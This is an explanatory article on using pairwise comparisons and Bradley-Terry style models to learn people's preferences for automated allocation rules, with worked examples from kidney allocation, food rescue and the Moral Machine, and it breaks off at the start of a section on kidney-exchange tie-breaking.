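# Using pairwise comparisons to learn what people want from automated decision rules, and when comparisons are enough

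## What a comparison asks and what is inferred from it

Pairwise comparison is a method of learning what people want by showing them two options at a time and asking which they prefer. Researchers use it, among other things, to design automated rules for decisions with moral stakes, such as who receives a donated kidney. In the kidney case, participants are told that two patients need the one available kidney and are asked who should get it. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of kidney allocation, participants compared three such pairs. The patients in the first pair differed in only two features, one favouring patient A and the other patient B, so a considered answer meant weighing one feature against the other.

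One answer of this kind is of little use by itself, but from a few dozen a researcher can infer a rule for choosing between patients nobody asked about. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) wanted to replace the ad hoc weights that committees had set for kidney exchanges, which match living donors with patients. They turned people's judgements about patients into a weight for each type of patient, then used these weights in the algorithm that decides who gets an organ across a whole exchange.

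### Cases, outputs and rules

Flanigan and Si (2026) define the problem formally in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. A *case* (their word is "input") is one situation that calls for a decision, such as a particular kidney that could go to either of two patients. An *output* is what the rule does in that case. Each case x has its own set of permitted outputs, Y(x), which here contains patient A and patient B. A *decision rule* is a function F that gives one permitted output, F(x) in Y(x), for every case x in X, the set of cases it may be applied to. The rule doesn't have to be simple or sensible. "Always choose the younger patient" is a decision rule, and so is a long table with an arbitrary choice for each case.

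The most direct way to learn what someone wants from a rule would be to have them rank all the possible rules, but there are too many to rank. A single yes-or-no case allows two rules, and each further case doubles the number, so n cases allow 2ⁿ rules. Twenty cases allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Ranking that many rules by comparing two at a time would take more than 19 million comparisons, even if each comparison were chosen as efficiently as possible. At ten seconds each, that is about six years of nonstop work.

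Real studies quickly exceed twenty cases. Freedman and colleagues described their fictional patients by three two-valued attributes, which gives 8 types of patient and 28 pairs of different types. If each pair counts as a case, there are 2²⁸ possible rules, about 268 million, but a participant can compare all 28 pairs in one sitting. With ten two-valued attributes, there are 1,024 types of patient and more than half a million pairs, too many for a participant to compare. The researcher then asks about a sample of pairs and uses a statistical model to infer the answers for the rest.

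### Local and rule-level comparisons

In a *local comparison*, a respondent chooses which of two outputs a rule should give in one fixed case. Most people would take the kidney question as a question about two patients, but it is also a choice between two rules that differ only in that case. Flanigan and Si make this exact. They start with any rule F, the *background rule*, which determines the output in every other case. Setting the output in the case at hand to patient A gives one rule, and setting it to patient B gives another. The respondent judges which of these two rules is better.

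The question usually doesn't specify the background rule, meaning how all the other cases are decided. With twenty yes-or-no cases, the other nineteen can be decided in 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways. One local comparison therefore corresponds to 524,288 different comparisons between rules, and the participant can give only one answer for all of them.

Whether this matters depends on what the participant cares about. In a small example from Flanigan and Si, there are two recipients, a and b, and two cases, each with one good to hand out. This allows four rules: both goods to a, both to b, or one each in either order. Suppose a participant is asked who should get the first good without being told who gets the second. If a gets the second, the choice is between giving a both goods and giving each recipient one. If b gets the second, the choice is between giving each recipient one and giving b both.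 A participant who wants both recipients to get something should answer "b" in the first situation and "a" in the second, but can't tell which situation the question is about. A participant who thinks a has the stronger claim to each good answers "a" in both, so doesn't need to know.

In a *rule-level comparison*, participants judge which of two whole rules, or their overall results, is better. In the example, they would judge whether one recipient should get both goods or each should get one. The participant who wants the goods shared can answer that immediately. Some questions fall in between. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), a critique of preference elicitation that draws on school assignment, distinguishes preferences over a system's outputs from preferences over its parameters. A family might report how much weight each factor in the choice of a school should carry,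 instead of ranking schools. Changing one weight can change the output in many cases, so a question about weights is also a question about much of the rule.

### From answers to a rule

The usual procedure has three steps. The researcher first asks the participant a series of local comparisons. These are often *forced comparisons*, in which the participant must pick an option and cannot answer "undecided". The researcher then fits a model of how the participant's wishes produce their answers. The model usually gives every output a hidden score and assumes the participant is more likely to pick the output with the higher score (the best-known version is the Bradley-Terry model). Fitting it means finding the scores that best reproduce the answers. Finally, the researcher uses the scores to derive a rule that chooses the highest-scoring output in every case, including cases that were not in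 the survey.

The second step also restricts which rules can be inferred. Suppose each of the eight types of patient in the kidney example gets one score, with no ties. A rule that follows the scores must rank the types in a single order, and only 40,320 of the 268 million possible rules do that. If a participant prefers type 1 to type 2, type 2 to type 3, and type 3 to type 1, no set of scores can agree with all three answers, so the model must treat at least one as a mistake.

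Flanigan and Si find two assumptions in this procedure. The first is that whatever a person wants from the rule as a whole will show up in their answers to individual cases. But someone who wants a disadvantaged group to receive its proper share of kidneys cares about a total, which no single pair of patients can show. The second is that people can always answer decisively, so that whoever picks patient A thinks A is the better choice, apart from some random error. But a participant who has strong reasons for both patients, and no way to settle between them, must also pick one, and that pick looks the same in the data as a confident one.

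The two assumptions can fail separately. A participant may care nothing for totals and still be unable to choose between two patients. Another may know exactly what overall pattern they want but have no idea how to express it when asked about one pair. Flanigan and Si aim to work out when answers to pairwise comparisons can faithfully reflect how people think the rule should work, not to abandon the comparisons. They mainly use proofs and simulations, which can establish what goes wrong if people hold certain kinds of wishes. Finding out how many people hold them takes empirical study.

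### Where the method came from

Psychologists were asking people to make forced choices long before anyone thought of automating kidney allocation. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) covered comparisons in which the observer could not call the two things equal. Thurstone started from the fact that the same observer, comparing the same two things on different occasions, does not always give the same answer, and he used this inconsistency to measure how different the two things seem to that person. For example, the more consistently someone judges one handwriting sample better than another, the farther apart the two lie on that person's hidden scale of excellence.

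Thurstone applied the method to a moral question in the same year. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, 266 students at the University of Chicago compared 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, in all 171 possible pairs and underlined the more serious one in each. The instructions told them to underline one even if the two seemed equally serious and they had to guess. No more than five students left any given pair unmarked. The scale he derived fitted the answers rather well. For instance, it implied that 83 per cent of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent did. For a few other pairs, the implied and actual percentages differed by as much as 8 or 9 points.

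A ranking inferred from many comparisons can also contradict what most people said about a particular pair. When the students compared homicide with rape, 56 per cent called homicide more serious, yet rape came out higher on the scale because the comparisons with other offences raised its position. Thurstone thought unreliable data might explain the discrepancy.

The model that most researchers now use came out of food testing. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalled that his interest began with judgements of qualities such as taste and smell, where people do better and tire less with few samples at a time. The model he published with Terry in 1952 made no allowance for ties. Unknown to them, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model for chess in 1928, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023). Their paper, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry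 model*, describes a quiet quarter of a century after the work of Zermelo and Thurstone, then lists later uses from wine tasting to the development of language models. The assumption about local answers does little harm in a taste test, because which of two roasts a judge prefers does not normally depend on what everyone else is eating.

Economists were slower to accept asking people what they would choose. *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) describes how Thurstone presented an experiment on hats, shoes and overcoats to the Econometric Society in 1931 and met scepticism that such answers could predict behaviour in a market. Sustained use of such questions began only with conjoint analysis, which grew out of measurement theory of the 1960s. Conjoint analysis treats a product as a bundle of attributes and estimates how much each attribute adds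 to its appeal. Early versions asked people to rank and rate attributes. In 1983 Louviere and Woodworth, and Hensher and Louviere, introduced surveys in which people choose from a menu, such as paper towels that differ in price, number of sheets and absorbency. According to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), this choice-based form, also known as the discrete choice experiment, has become standard.

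Such models won economists over because their predictions could be tested. Daniel McFadden, one of the founders of discrete-choice analysis, describes an early test in *Access Magazine*. Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, officials forecast that it would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden's team, modelling the choices of individual travellers, predicted 6.3 per cent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. He concedes that they were partly right for the wrong reasons, since they had overestimated how far people would walk to a station. Ben-Akiva and colleagues base the case for choice-based surveys on a record of predictions like this, and note that stated preferences remain controversial for things that nobody buys, such as an undamaged environment.

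A rule for allocating kidneys is in that second position. Participants will not later buy or use the rule in a way that reveals whether it was the one they wanted. A researcher can hold back some of the answers and check whether the model predicts them, but because those answers are also local comparisons, a model can predict them well and still miss something participants want from the rule as a whole.

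### One person's wishes and many people's

Thurstone derived his law for one observer who judges each pair many times. His 266 students each judged every pair once, and he treated them as one person whose opinion fluctuates. He called this "a weak point in the argument", but elsewhere thought it safe so long as prejudices did not split the group in some curious way.

Bradley gives a small example of such a split. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three different diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 only once in ten comparisons, and diets 2 and 3 seven times each. The second judge chose diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. The combined counts of 8, 12 and 10 suggest mild preferences, with diet 2 first and diet 1 last. This describes neither judge, since the first strongly disliked diet 1 and the second liked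 it best.

Learning what each person wants and combining many people's wishes are separate tasks, which *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) calls eliciting and aggregating. Most work on decision rules has focused on eliciting. The few papers that combine individual rules directly tend to take the plain average of the fitted parameters, and *The End Justifies the Mean* raises the concern that a fixed rule, applied repeatedly, may consistently favor some viewpoints and override others. Flanigan and Si leave out aggregation and study a single individual because both of their assumptions can fail even for one person. If the comparisons did not capture something that every participant wanted from the rule as a whole, an average of the fitted models will not capture it either.

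## From answers to a decision rule: fitting a model and choosing the questions

Once a participant has answered a few dozen local comparisons, the researcher fits a model to the answers and derives a decision rule from the model. A researcher who fits the model while the survey is running can also use it to decide what to ask next.

### The score-based choice model

A score-based choice model gives every output y in every case x a hidden score, V(x, y). The chance that the participant chooses y over y′ is

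P(y over y′) = h(V(x, y) − V(x, y′)),

where h is a function that turns a difference between scores into a probability. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and h(−t) = 1 − h(t), so the chances of the two answers add up to 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance. No probability is left over for "undecided", although some extensions of the model allow ties.

Researchers mostly use one of two functions for h. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function, h(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and the Thurstone-Mosteller model uses Φ(t), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of t. Both models can be explained by supposing that a random amount is added to each score when the participant decides, and that the participant picks the output with the higher total. Drawing these amounts from a normal distribution gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and drawing them from a Gumbel distribution,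 which looks like a bell curve with one long tail, gives Bradley-Terry. The choice matters little in practice because the fitted models are usually very similar, as Hamilton and colleagues note.

In the logistic version, odds multiply. If a participant chooses A over B with odds of 2 to 1, and B over C with odds of 3 to 1, the model implies odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, even if nobody asks about that pair. The model therefore needs few parameters, but it can't represent probabilities that break this rule. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, and the model derives them all from n − 1 free parameters. For the eight types of kidney patient, it derives 28 probabilities from 7 parameters.

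There are seven numbers, not eight, because only differences between scores matter. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the researcher can set any one score to zero and measure the others relative to it. For the same reason, the model treats a choice between two patients with very strong claims exactly like a choice between two with weak claims if the gap in scores is the same.

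### Scores built from features

If every case had its own unrelated scores, an answer about one pair of patients would be no guide to any other pair. Researchers get round this by describing each output with a set of features and making the score a weighted sum of them:

V(x, y) = w₁ψ₁(x, y) + w₂ψ₂(x, y) + … + w_dψ_d(x, y).

Each ψ is a number that describes the output, such as the years of life a patient would gain from the transplant or how well a particular kidney matches a particular patient. The weights w are the same in every case, so what the researcher learns about them from one pair applies to all the others.

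In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a model of this kind for kidney allocation. They described each patient by eight features, including child dependents, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes, and each participant compared 60 pairs of patients in a session. In the linear Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing patient A over patient B is a weighted sum of the differences between their features. The researchers could therefore estimate the weights with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

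A weighted sum assumes that features trade off at a constant rate. If one extra dependent is worth two extra years of life, it is worth two years whether the patient has no dependents or five. The model cannot represent someone who cares a lot about whether a patient has any dependents but little about how many, unless the researcher adds "has any dependents" as a separate feature. A neural network can replace the weighted sum, as in the training of language models, and learn such patterns without the added feature, but it has many more parameters to estimate.

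### A worked example

This example compares two patients on two features, life years gained and number of dependents, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Patient A is (0.8, 0.2) and patient B is (0.4, 0.9). To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that only two sets of weights are possible.

| Weights (life years, dependents) | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 67% |
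| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 40% |

The last column depends on a noise parameter, β, which multiplies the difference between the scores before h turns it into a probability. Here β is 10, the value Flanigan and Si use in their simulations. With the first weights, the difference is 0.07, so the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.7)), or about 67 per cent. The same difference would give a chance of about 99.9 per cent if β were 100, and about 52 per cent if it were 1.

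Suppose the researcher first considers the two sets of weights equally likely, and the participant answers "A". By Bayes' rule, the researcher multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that answer, which gives 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33 for the first weights and 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 for the second. Dividing 0.33 by the total of 0.53 raises the probability of the first weights to about 62 per cent. The answer "B" would have lowered it to about 36 per cent.

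So the researcher learns little from a single answer. If the answers were independent, reaching 95 per cent certainty would take roughly twenty answers about pairs like this one.

### Fitting the weights and deriving the rule

Maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit these models, finds the weights that make the participant's answers most probable. Suppose the weight on life years can now be any number w from 0 to 1, with the rest on dependents. A's score then exceeds B's by 1.1w − 0.7. If the participant has answered only once and chose A, the fitted w is 1, which gives dependents no weight. If the participant saw the pair three times and chose A twice, the fitted w is about 0.70, where the model gives A a two-thirds chance.

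With few answers, maximum likelihood can fail to produce finite estimates. Fang and colleagues give the example of an item that wins every comparison, so its estimated score rises without limit. A finite and unique solution exists only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. The linear model has the same problem when β is not fixed in advance. If some set of weights puts the chosen patient ahead in every pair, doubling those weights makes every answer more probable, as does each further doubling. A participant who answers a short survey consistently can easily produce such data. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights.

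Bayesian fitting avoids the problem by starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights describing the researcher's beliefs before seeing any answers. Each answer updates the prior, as in the worked example, and the result is the *posterior*. Taking the single most probable weights in the posterior amounts to maximum likelihood with a penalty. Keeping the whole posterior also shows how uncertain the weights still are.

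To get a rule, the researcher needs one set of weights. Flanigan and Si use the posterior average, which after one answer of "A" in the example is about (0.66, 0.34). The rule then picks the output with the highest score in each case:

F(x) = the y in Y(x) with the largest w₁ψ₁(x, y) + … + w_dψ_d(x, y).

Patient A scores 0.60 and patient B 0.57, so A gets the kidney. The rule also covers cases that weren't in the survey. If a third patient with features (0.6, 0.7) were also waiting, that patient would score 0.63 and get the kidney, although the participant compared only A and B.

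The fitted model puts the chance that the participant would choose A over B at about 57 per cent, but in this last step the rule gives the kidney to A every time two such patients compete for one. That is right if the other 43 per cent is error, but not if the participant wants patients like B to get some of the kidneys.

### Choosing the next question

Some questions are much more useful than others. A survey that asks about random pairs will spend part of the participant's time on pairs whose answer is obvious, so researchers often let a program choose each question in the light of the answers so far. A common method is Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. The version in Flanigan and Si's simulations works like this:

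1. The program represents the current posterior by a sample of 200 possible weight vectors.
2. It draws 50 candidate questions at random, because scoring every possible pair would take too long.
3. It estimates how much information about the weights each candidate would be expected to provide, and asks the best one.
4. It updates the posterior with the participant's answer and draws a new sample of weights.
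5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a stopping condition applies. In one experiment this was a limit of 100 questions. In another, the program stopped once the average weights had moved by less than 0.01 five times in a row.

Step 3 uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no answer, it is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected information from a question is

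H(the average prediction) − the average of H(each prediction),

where each sampled weight vector makes its own prediction about the answer. The first term measures how unsure the program is about what the participant will answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the weights, because people's answers are noisy. Only the difference between the two can teach the program anything about the weights.

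In the worked example, before any answers, the two sets of weights predict "A" with probabilities of 67 and 40 per cent. The average is 53 per cent, which has an entropy of 0.997 bits. The two separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.944 bits, so the answer is expected to give about 0.05 bits of information about which weights are right. Asking about two identical patients would give no information, even though the answer would be as uncertain as possible, because both sets of weights predict "A" with a probability of 50 per cent. A pair in which one patient is far ahead on both features would also give no information, because both sets of weights predict the same near-certain answer.

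A better question would compare a patient at (0.54, 0) with one at (0, 1). The predictions are 69 and 32 per cent, and the question yields about 0.10 bits of information. With questions this good, the researcher would need about ten answers instead of twenty to be 95 per cent sure.

A simpler method is to ask whichever question has the most uncertain answer, but this would rate the two identical patients as highly as any pair. Houlsby and colleagues tested such a method, and it did badly on artificial data with a noisy region because it didn't account for how much of the uncertainty was noise. BALD clearly beat random questions and was the best or among the best of nine methods across their datasets. It sometimes did poorly on the first few questions, so they suggest picking those at random. They did not test BALD on people's moral choices. Their three preference datasets were numerical data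 that the researchers had converted into comparisons.

Flanigan and Si simulated participants who weigh five features and answer exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. After 25 questions, the learned rule's average regret (how much worse it was than the best rule) was about 1 per cent of the gap between the best and worst candidates in a typical case. The weights took longer to learn, and after 100 questions their errors still added up to about 0.16 out of a possible 2. A researcher who only wants good decisions can therefore stop much earlier than one who wants to report how much a participant values each feature.

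BALD is efficient, but it tends to pick questions where the scores are close, and people's answers to those questions are the least stable. It also counts only information about the weights in the model. If a participant cares about something the model leaves out, BALD does not favor questions that would reveal it.

### When only the best option matters

A researcher who only needs to find the best item on a fixed list can ask even fewer questions. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) propose a simple procedure for this in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*. Their participants give ratios, such as one option being three times as good as another, instead of just choosing the better option. Comparing every pair of 15 options would take 105 such judgements, many of them between options that have no chance of being the best.

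The procedure starts with enough comparisons to link all the options. It then ranks the options, asks the participant to compare the top one with the highest-ranked option it has not yet been compared with, and ranks them again. If a new option moves to the top, the next questions are about that one. Once the top option has been compared with every other option, the procedure moves on to the option in second place.

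After each answer, the program calculates each challenger's probability of beating the leader by more than a set tolerance, then adds up these probabilities. The total is an upper limit on the chance that the leader is worse than the best option by more than the tolerance. In the recommended version, the tolerance is 5 per cent and questioning stops when the total falls to 10 per cent. Questioning also stops after 2n additional comparisons for n options, even if the total is still higher.

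A published table of comparisons between seven drinks illustrates a stricter version, with no tolerance. After the six opening comparisons, water led, and the chance that another drink was really the best was at most 35 per cent. Two more answers lowered that limit to 5 per cent, so the procedure could stop after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

In simulations with 11 and 15 options, the recommended stopping rule saved 11 to 36 per cent of the additional comparisons. In 28 to 70 per cent of runs, depending on the setting, the total fell far enough to end the run before it reached the cap. In those runs, the chosen option was more than 5 per cent worse than the best at most 9.5 per cent of the time, just within the 10 per cent target. The 9.5 per cent figure came from the noisiest setting, and its margin of error extends well above the target. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek did not test the procedure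 on people, who may get tired or be swayed by the order of the questions. They regard such a test as the main next step.

The procedure saves questions by ignoring the lower part of the ranking, but a rule for allocating kidneys can't ignore it. Two patients who rank low overall may be the only two who match a particular kidney, and the rule must still choose between them. In the simulations, a method that chose questions to measure all the options accurately did well on the overall ranking but found the winner less often. The procedure would be better suited to choosing from a shortlist of complete rules, with each question asking people to compare two of them.

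### What accurate predictions show

Researchers usually check a fitted model by holding back some of the answers and seeing how well it predicts them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) reports such tests on kidney comparisons from two studies, with 15 and 40 participants. For each participant, the researchers fitted models to 70 per cent of the answers and measured their accuracy on the rest, repeating this 20 times. They compared their own model, based on how people reach decisions, with Bradley-Terry, logistic regression, decision trees and several others.

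This is a sensible test, but a model's accuracy depends heavily on how many easy pairs the test contains. Even someone who knew that the participant's weights were exactly (0.7, 0.3) could predict the choice between A and B only 67 per cent of the time. If one patient were better by 0.7 on both features, either set of weights would predict the answer 99.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy also depends on the participant. Keswani and colleagues found higher error rates for people whose answers changed between sessions.

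Similar weights are also hard to tell apart with a small test set. If patients' features are random, the weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) lead to different choices in only about 6 per cent of pairs. A test set made up of 30 per cent of a 60-question session has 18 answers, so the two sets of weights would be expected to differ on about one of them.

A larger survey would fix that, but the held-back answers would still be about single cases. Flanigan and Si use an example with two goods and two recipients, a and b, to show that a model can predict such answers perfectly and still produce a bad rule. Suppose a participant wants the goods shared but thinks a should get slightly more than half. The participant then considers it a little worse to leave a with nothing than to leave b with nothing. When asked about either good without knowing who gets the other, the participant leans towards a.

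A model that gives recipient a the higher score in both cases reproduces these answers perfectly, and would also perfectly predict any number of answers the researcher held back. But the resulting rule gives both goods to a, whereas the participant's two favourite rules give each recipient one. The closer the participant's ideal is to an even split, the closer this rule comes to being the worst of the four.

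Poor predictions are also hard to interpret. They may come from careless answers, a missing feature, or a wish about the overall pattern, since some such wishes produce answers that no set of scores can match, even with unlimited data. In the example with two goods, though, the predictions don't reveal the problem, so the researcher would need a rule-level comparison to find it.

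## How comparisons have been used to design allocation rules with the people affected

A rule for allocating food or organs affects many people, so researchers who fit a model for each participant still have to combine the models. Three projects published between 2017 and 2020 questioned people and built a working rule from their answers. The rules covered donated food, self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes, and ties in kidney exchanges. Only the food project asked people whom the rule would affect. The car project asked visitors to a website, and the kidney project asked paid online workers.

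### Donated food in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit that collects surplus food from shops and other donors and sends it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. An employee called a dispatcher decides where each donation goes, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The non-profit wanted an algorithm to reduce the dispatchers' work and spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against driving distance.

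*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work on this algorithm with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The researchers did not include the people who eat the food, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them.

In each question, participants chose which of two organisations should get a donation. They saw eight features: the type of food, the driving time, the organisation's size, the time since its last donation, its total donations over the past three months, and the poverty rate, income and access to fresh food in the area it served.

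The last two features let participants who wanted the food spread widely express that preference by choosing the organisation that had received less. In effect, the question filled in part of the background rule, but not all of it. A participant who wanted half of all the food to go to the poorest areas would have needed a city-wide total, which the question didn't include.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 random comparisons while thinking aloud, and the researchers fitted a linear Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers. Participants who continued then wrote their own scoring rule, giving points to each feature. Thirteen of them answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so the researchers could retrain the learned model. Finally, 15 participants chose between their learned model and their written rule without knowing which was which. They saw a graph of each and every test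 pair on which the two disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten chose the learned model and five chose the written rule.

For the 14 participants with complete data, the learned models predicted an average of 83 per cent of the answers to 50 new comparisons, and the handwritten rules predicted 78 per cent. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56 to 94 per cent. Many participants built their learned model last, so it had the advantage of reflecting their latest thinking.

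One participant chose his handwritten rule even though it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought a policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers, so the learned model's accuracy in predicting them didn't persuade him. A staff member's two models also differed. Her handwritten rule favoured poorer areas, but the comparisons made her think about day-to-day operations, such as driving time. She kept the learned model because she decided driving time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

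### Combining rankings with Borda count

Lee and colleagues combined the models using Borda count, a voting rule in which every voter ranks all the options. Each voter's ranking gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the most points in total wins. Participants don't have to vote on each donation, because a program uses their models to rank the organisations for them.

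Suppose five models each rank three organisations. Three models rank the pantry first, the shelter second and the youth club third. The other two rank the shelter first, the youth club second and the pantry third.

| | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three models | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the two models | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The shelter wins, although most of the models rank the pantry first. Borda count often favours an option that everyone ranks fairly high over one that divides the voters.

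The result can also depend on an option that has no chance of winning. If the youth club is closed that day, only two organisations remain, and first place earns one point. The pantry then beats the shelter by 3 points to 2, although each model's ranking of the two is unchanged. Whoever decides which options to list can therefore affect which of them wins.

Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. All but one wanted the weight to depend on the group's role. On average they gave 46 per cent of the vote to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Even donors gave their own group little weight, since donors have no part in the process after they hand over the food. Because each group's share was divided equally among its members, one staff member's model counted about eight times as much as one donor's.

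### Effects on distribution and trust

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is perfectly equal, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
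| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median delivery distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly than dispatchers did, sent more of it to poorer areas and shortened the typical drive. Choosing at random among the available organisations spread the food more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32, so much of the improvement in evenness could have come from any method that didn't depend on dispatchers' habits. The participants' models made more difference to how much food went to poorer areas. The algorithm favoured these areas, whereas dispatchers' choices and random choices both roughly followed the spread of poverty among the organisations.

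The simulation accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepted. But it applied the algorithm's choices directly, while the actual tool would show a dispatcher the top twelve organisations and let the dispatcher choose. How much the tool would change the distribution depends on how often dispatchers would follow its recommendations.

In interviews, all the participants said that 412 Food Rescue's concern for fairness and its inclusion of several groups made them trust the algorithm more and think it fairer. Eight also became more sympathetic to the organisation, some because they had experienced how hard the decisions were. One volunteer still thought the algorithm fair but trusted the organisation less after learning that its staff gave less weight than she did to poverty, income and access to food.

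These interviews had no comparison group, and the participants had spent many hours with the researchers. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. Someone who had only heard that others took part might feel differently.

### Averaging over a million models

Edmond Awad and colleagues created the Moral Machine, a website, to study how people decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In each of 13 dilemmas, the visitor chooses which group of characters will die. The groups may be passengers or pedestrians, and some of the pedestrians are crossing illegally. The 20 types of character include a pregnant woman, a male athlete and a dog.

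In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18 million of these answers from 1.3 million people to build a decision rule. They fitted a linear Thurstone-Mosteller model with 23 features to each person's answers, then averaged everyone's weights. With the averaged weights, a car can calculate one score for each outcome and choose the highest, since it couldn't run 1.3 million models in the split second it has to act.

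The individual models are weak because visitors gave only about 14 answers each, too few to determine 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise to cancel out in the average. In their simulations with 20 features, the learned models led to the same collective choice as the voters' true weights 75 per cent of the time with 30 answers per person and 88 per cent with 100. They also pointed to later work that improves each person's estimate by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) deals with the same shortage of answers by fitting one model per country.

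Noothigattu and colleagues call their system voting-based, but the choice of voting rule makes no difference once they average the weights. The average model describes people who share the same underlying scores and differ only by random noise. They prove that in such a population, the outcome with the highest score wins, or at least ties for first place, under Borda count and most other common voting rules. The average model also avoids the problem with the youth club, because adding or removing an option doesn't change the others' scores. But averaging removes all information about how much people disagreed.

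The researchers compared the average model's choices with a Borda count based on the individual models to see how much the averaging changed the results. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of test cases with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. The average was therefore a good summary of the fitted models, but these figures don't measure how well the models predict what people would choose.

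### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how often this kind of averaging produces the outcome a minority prefers. Their simplified model divides the population into a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. They counted only cases in which the two groups want different outcomes.

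With two features, each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow. Only its direction matters, because doubling all the weights leaves every choice the same. If the arrows point in the same direction, the groups never disagree. At 90 degrees apart they disagree in half of all cases, assuming that the options are spread evenly in every direction. The rule uses the average of the two arrows, weighted by the size of each group. The share of disputed cases that the minority wins is then

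(angle between the average and the majority's arrow) ÷ (angle between the two groups' arrows).

If a minority makes up 30 per cent of the people and its arrow is 90 degrees from the majority's, the average lies about 23 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 23/90, or 26 per cent, of the disputed cases. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, the average is about 19 degrees from the majority's arrow and the minority wins 13 per cent, because the two arrows largely cancel out and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction. The minority therefore wins less than its 30 per cent share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

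That calculation assumes that the groups report their weights honestly. If they can misreport them, the majority can always exaggerate just enough to cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority wins every disputed case whenever the groups reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report. With a minority of 30 per cent, an equilibrium exists as long as the groups' true arrows are less than about 155 degrees apart. People can manipulate the result this way only if they know roughly what the average will be. Lee and colleagues thought such manipulation unlikely in their project, because each participant's model affects many donations that nobody can predict.

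Switching to Borda count wouldn't necessarily help the minority. With two options, Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so a minority of 30 per cent in this two-group model would win none of the disputed cases. The close agreement between the Moral Machine average and Borda count therefore doesn't show that averaging treats minorities well. If the rule used the median of each weight instead of the average, no one person could gain by misreporting, but the majority would still win every disputed case.

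Feffer and colleagues also consider picking one person at random and following that person's model. The minority then wins its proportional share on average, and nobody gains by lying, but a decision about who lives could depend on who was picked. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* explores voting rules that aim for proportional influence over a series of decisions. It tests them on the Moral Machine data, with the country models as voters, and cautions that the results don't show that such models are ready for use.

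### Breaking ties between kidney matchings

In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with each other. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps, called a matching, that gives the most patients a transplant. Several matchings often tie. For example, a patient with blood type A and a donor of type B may be able to swap with either of two pairs in which the patient has type B and the donor type A, so one of those two pairs must miss out.

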